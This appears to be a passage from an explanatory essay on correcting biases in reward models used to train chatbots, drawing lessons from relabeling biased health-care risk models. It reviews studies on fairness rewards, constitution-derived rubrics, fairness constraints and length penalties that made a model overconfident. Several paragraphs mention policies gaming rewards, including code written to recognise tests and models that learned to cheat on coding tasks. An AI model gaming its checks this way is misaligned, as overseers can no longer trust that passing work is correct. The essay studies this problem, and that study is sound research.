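| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| The released chatbot | Check its answers for errors, without learning how the reward scored them |
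| Scores for any answers the auditor submits | Compare answers with equal rewards and test rewritten versions |
| The preference labels | See whether the raters' choices show the same bias |
| The reward model's internal activity | Train a detector like the Auditor |
| Versions of the policy saved during training | Follow a bias as it grows or disappears |

An auditor could run the equal-reward test with scores alone, which a company could provide without sharing the reward model or its training data. The company would have to provide scores from the reward it actually uses and update them when that reward changes. To find out whether the raters caused a gap, the auditor would also need the preference labels, or the company would have to run the retraining experiment itself, as the maker of the cost model did after outside researchers shared their findings.

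## Which relabeling lessons carry over to reward models?

When the maker of the cost model retrained it on an index of predicted health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%. Researchers have also repaired decision models in other ways, and each main repair has a counterpart in training from human feedback.

| Repair of a decision model | Counterpart for a reward model |
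|---|---|
| A closer label, such as chronic conditions instead of cost | Ratings from experts, or labels based on how things turned out |
| An index that combines several measures | A rubric that scores many behaviors separately |
| A measured outcome, such as a blood test | A task that a program can check |
| A statistical constraint on how the model treats groups | A reward model trained under a fairness constraint |

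### Better-informed labels

Experts can spot mistakes that ordinary raters miss, but they don't always agree on what a good answer is. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using the same rubric. Only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the responses. If that share is 20%, averaging the ratings of 16 psychiatrists would raise it to 80%, as long as their differences were random. But interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so the average would depend on which frameworks the 16 used.

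One experiment comes close to the health care study's comparison of three labels. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score each step of a language model's reasoning for social bias. The steps came from answers to about 4,400 questions in BBQ, a benchmark that often gives too little information, so a model may rely on stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini labeled all 255,000 steps as biased or unbiased.

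The researchers then had a language model write 32 chains of reasoning about each new decision, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and gave the fairer ones more weight in the final vote. In one case, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.93 and one that relied on race scored 0.70, so the first counted about 3.2 times as much at the setting they used. The method reduced the gap in false positives between Black and White defendants by 25% to 75% without lowering accuracy. However, those error rates count only recorded reoffending.

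BBQ also comes with an answer key, which Hall and colleagues tried as an alternative to labels from another AI model. The key shows only whether the final answer was right, so they had to copy that result onto every step. A reward model trained on these labels reduced disparities less, and another version, which used the key to judge whole lines of reasoning, increased them for the defendants. A correctly recorded outcome can therefore be a poor label for the reasoning that led to it.

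GPT-4o-mini's labels were also biased. They matched human judgments on 75% of a small sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%. The model sometimes marked a step as biased just because it mentioned a person's group. In one failure, reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but didn't rely on it scored 0.744, and reasoning that used the stereotype scored 0.745.

### A rubric with 89 parts

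The manufacturer's index had two parts, whereas the reward in *From Constitutions to Control*, published in September 2026, has 89. The researchers used Claude to turn Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept the 89 that varied among their test answers or that they planned to adjust.

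The researchers had the model they were going to train score candidate answers on each criterion and rank the answers using the constitution as its guide. They then fitted the weights that best reproduced those rankings. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, so the weights show which behaviors it favors. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

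An ordinary reward model could contain the same incentive without anyone noticing. Here the researchers could replace the weight with a penalty. They used the new reward to pick the best candidate answer to each prompt, and trained the models to imitate those answers. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including for a type of text the models hadn't been trained on. Some of the difference remained, partly because of grading errors. Even a large penalty favors the more sycophantic answer if the grader gives that answer the lower sycophancy score.

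A developer can also rule out such incentives in advance with *sign constraints*, which require the weight on a desirable behavior to be zero or positive and the weight on an undesirable one to be zero or negative. The data still determine the size of each weight. Under this rule, Gemma's reward could not have had a positive weight on sycophancy. But that weight could have been zero, and the reward could still have favored sycophancy indirectly through other criteria correlated with it.

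The researchers also tested whether using a rubric limits the effect of biased labels. They had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and changed a growing share of the preference labels to favor the stereotypical choice. As the bias in the labels increased, policies trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often. They also recommended stereotypical movies more often, although movies weren't in the training data. Policies trained with the rubric changed little with or without sign constraints, so their stability didn't depend on the constraints.

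The protection came from leaving who benefits out of the rubric. One criterion measures whether people are treated differently because of their gender, but not which gender is favored. Recommending nursing only to women and recommending it only to men would both count as different treatment, so no weight on this criterion can favor one over the other. The knee network was protected in a similar way because it received only the X-ray. The paper builds on Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that giving a model fewer features can help when its label is biased.

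Leaving criteria out of the rubric also causes problems, because a behavior with no criterion doesn't affect the score. A policy could exploit that gap, but the experiments were unlikely to reveal this because the researchers chose from fixed sets of answers and then trained on the ones they chose. That optimizes the reward much less strongly than repeatedly training a policy on its own new answers.

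### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can evaluate a model's output without relying on a rater's impression, much as a blood test doesn't depend on a doctor's impression of the patient. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run a model's code against a set of tests. Developers can use the result as the reward, without a reward model. This is the closest equivalent to relabeling with a measured outcome, because raters' preferences for length or confidence no longer affect the label.

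Suppose a faulty program fails on 10% of inputs. A rater who tries three random inputs has a 27% chance of catching the fault. With 34 tests, the average in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the chance is 97%. That might satisfy an auditor, but training encourages the 3% of such programs that slip through, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. A program written to recognize the tests and return the expected results would pass every time. The models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks exploited this kind of weakness.

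Automatic checks also cover only part of what people want. Tests don't show whether code is easy to maintain, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Hall and colleagues note that no verified reward exists for fairness, so they had to rely on judgments of the reasoning.

### Requiring equal treatment of groups

Some developers of decision models leave the label alone and require the model to satisfy a fairness metric. In February 2026, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, applied this approach to reward models. Choi and colleagues divide the pairs of answers by a characteristic such as gender or race, and require the average probability that the reward model gives to people's actual choices to be nearly equal in every group. In simplified form, their training solves

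$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i\big(|q_1 - q_i| - \gamma_i\big)$$

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters and L is the usual penalty for failing to predict people's choices. q_i is the average probability in group i, and γ_i is the gap the developer will tolerate between that group and group 1. λ_i is a price on exceeding the tolerance, which rises during training for as long as the gap is too large. Two other versions equalize the averages separately for correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, or among people who share a characteristic, such as age, that may legitimately affect the answer.

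The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences that includes information about people's backgrounds. They then had each model choose among the answers to BBQ questions. The table covers questions with too little information to answer and shows the version that equalizes the overall averages. A bias score of zero means no preference for or against stereotypes.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
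|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

The "before" figures are for the original language models. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the constraint. In a second test, the reward models picked from ten generated answers. Across the three versions, average toxicity fell to between 19% and 46% of its usual level for Gemma, but stayed at 90% or more for the other two models.

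A more basic problem is that the constraint treats raters' choices as correct. Suppose raters prefer a condescending answer 80% of the time, whether the question is about women or men. A reward model that predicts 80% for both groups satisfies the constraint but has learned to favor condescending answers.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, apart from a small error term, training on a fairer reward produces a policy at least as fair as training on an ordinary reward does. They assume that a smaller fairness violation in the reward can't produce a larger one in the policy. Their other guarantee is that training can widen the gap between groups by at most √(2 × KL), where KL measures how far the policy has moved. The gap can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative once KL reaches 0.5, and choosing the best of just four answers can produce a KL of about 0.64. These results therefore can't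 replace tests of trained policies, which the paper mostly omits.

### The length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction that works on existing answers can fail once a policy trains on the corrected reward. In *bias substitution*, correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit a correlated feature instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) demonstrates this with one of the most common corrections, a penalty for long answers.

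The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with group relative policy optimization. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored each answer, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
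|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. The runs without a penalty matched the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. How often the model gave in to a user's opinion did not change significantly.

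The added confidence may be partly due to length, since hedging takes words. An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so the largest penalty lowers the score by about 0.7 points. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so dropping the hedge could raise the policy's reward in two ways.

The experiment leaves some doubt about whether optimization pressure moved to confidence. The paper's definition of substitution requires only that another irrelevant feature changes and quality doesn't improve. The loss of accuracy was much larger than the rise in confidence and could have a separate cause, such as the model leaving out reasoning that had helped it reach the right answer. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have thought the correction had worked.

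### Four policies, one audit

The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed audit set can tell a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, all normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. The reward is

$$a \times \text{length} + b \times \text{confidence} + w \times \text{quality}$$

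and the correction removes the first term. How this affects the trained policy depends on the answers the policy wrote before training. Write ρ for the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, and σ for the correlation between length and quality. With β again as the weight of the KL penalty, the correction changes average confidence by −aρ/β and average true reward by −aσw/β.

The table sets a, w and β to 1 and uses invented correlations for four starting policies.

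| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better quality, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Suppose an auditor checks the correction on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. The reward, the correction and the audit set are the same in all four rows, so every score computed from them is the same too, including accuracy, agreement with raters and the correlation between reward and length. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the audit set wouldn't help, because the four policies differ only in answers that the auditor hasn't seen.

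In this simple model, the auditor could solve the problem by sampling answers from the starting policy and measuring the two correlations. This is less reliable in practice, because answers too rare to appear in the sample can become common during training.

Audits that check only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by four leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as dividing β by four. In Gans's example with three answers, this would lower average quality from 0.850 to 0.555 if β started at 0.02. Removing a bias usually changes the scale, so a correction can unintentionally make training more or less aggressive.

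The second proof shows that developers can distinguish the outcomes by checking trained policies alone. They can train one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compare the policies' answers on average quality and on every feature that shouldn't matter. Changes in these measures define each outcome in the table, so the proof's conclusion is almost true by definition. The comparison requires a measure of true quality, which developers lack for most open-ended tasks, but they can still use the proof to decide which answers to have experts rate. The researchers recommend testing with at least two different starting policies and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

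### Thirty published corrections

Other researchers' published corrections have the same problem. One method adjusts rewards after training to remove their correlation with length. In a new test on five reward models, it reduced the average size of that correlation across a collection of answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy gains reward by choosing among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four most advanced reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of the four, the new correlation was stronger than the original one. On grade-school math problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher.

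The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. For five of them, quality fell in at least one reported or repeated test. Another 12 reported better quality from the resulting policies but didn't track the other features needed to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 provided the evidence the paper requires to call a correction successful, but this doesn't mean they all failed. Fein and colleagues' method, which is in the first group, still improved quality with four of the five reward models in the new tests.

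How training will change a policy is hard to predict from correlations alone. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who asked whether they had behaved badly, answers that took the person's side were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others. One might therefore expect a length penalty to increase sycophancy, but the training runs showed no significant increase.

Those runs used one small policy and one reward model, so they don't show how often substitution happens in larger systems. The recommended test also covers only the features a developer tracks, so the policy may have started to exploit something else even if length, confidence and sycophancy stay the same. Comparing averages can also miss a change, for example if a model becomes more confident about medicine and less confident about history.

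### The six conditions, applied to reward models

The first condition for successful relabeling was agreement on the target. It holds for math problems and mostly for code that has to pass tests, but often fails for advice or politics. A rubric can make the disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to choose its weights. *From Constitutions to Control* changed the weights on liberal and conservative arguments and thereby moved its three models across a political range comparable to that of existing models.

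Relabeling also requires a label closer to the intended goal. Where answers can be checked automatically, developers can easily get such a label for every answer. For other tasks, they can usually get expert ratings or delayed outcomes only for a sample. Unlike hospitals, which can't re-examine a patient as they were in 2014, developers can show an old answer to a new rater.

The third condition was that the new label depends less on irrelevant features, and that a separate measurement confirms this. A program that compares final answers ignores tone and length, so the condition largely holds for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, it has to be tested each time, because a new rater may introduce a new bias, as GPT-4o-mini did when it reacted to the mention of a group.

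Reward models do fairly well on the fourth condition, which concerned the inputs and the coverage of the training data. The knee researchers needed X-rays from Black patients, but a developer who lacks short or hedged correct answers can generate as many as needed. But an answer's text may not contain enough information to judge it. For example, a reward model can't verify that a cited court case exists unless it learned about the case in training or can look it up.

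The fifth condition, that past decisions had little effect on the outcomes, mostly holds for every kind of task, because scoring an answer doesn't change how correct it is. In health care, by contrast, a nurse can prevent the crisis that a risk model predicted. User ratings are an exception, since people who disliked earlier versions may have left and stopped rating.

Only the last condition, that the cases stay the same once the model is in use, fails for every kind of task, because a policy in training keeps producing new cases. An automatic check can test each new answer, so the remaining danger is in what the check doesn't cover. A reward model has to judge new answers using what it learned from old ones, as the Skywork model did when the length penalty changed what the policy wrote. Developers can collect new labels and correct the reward again, but unless they examine the resulting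 policy, they may use the next round to remove a bias that the last correction created.
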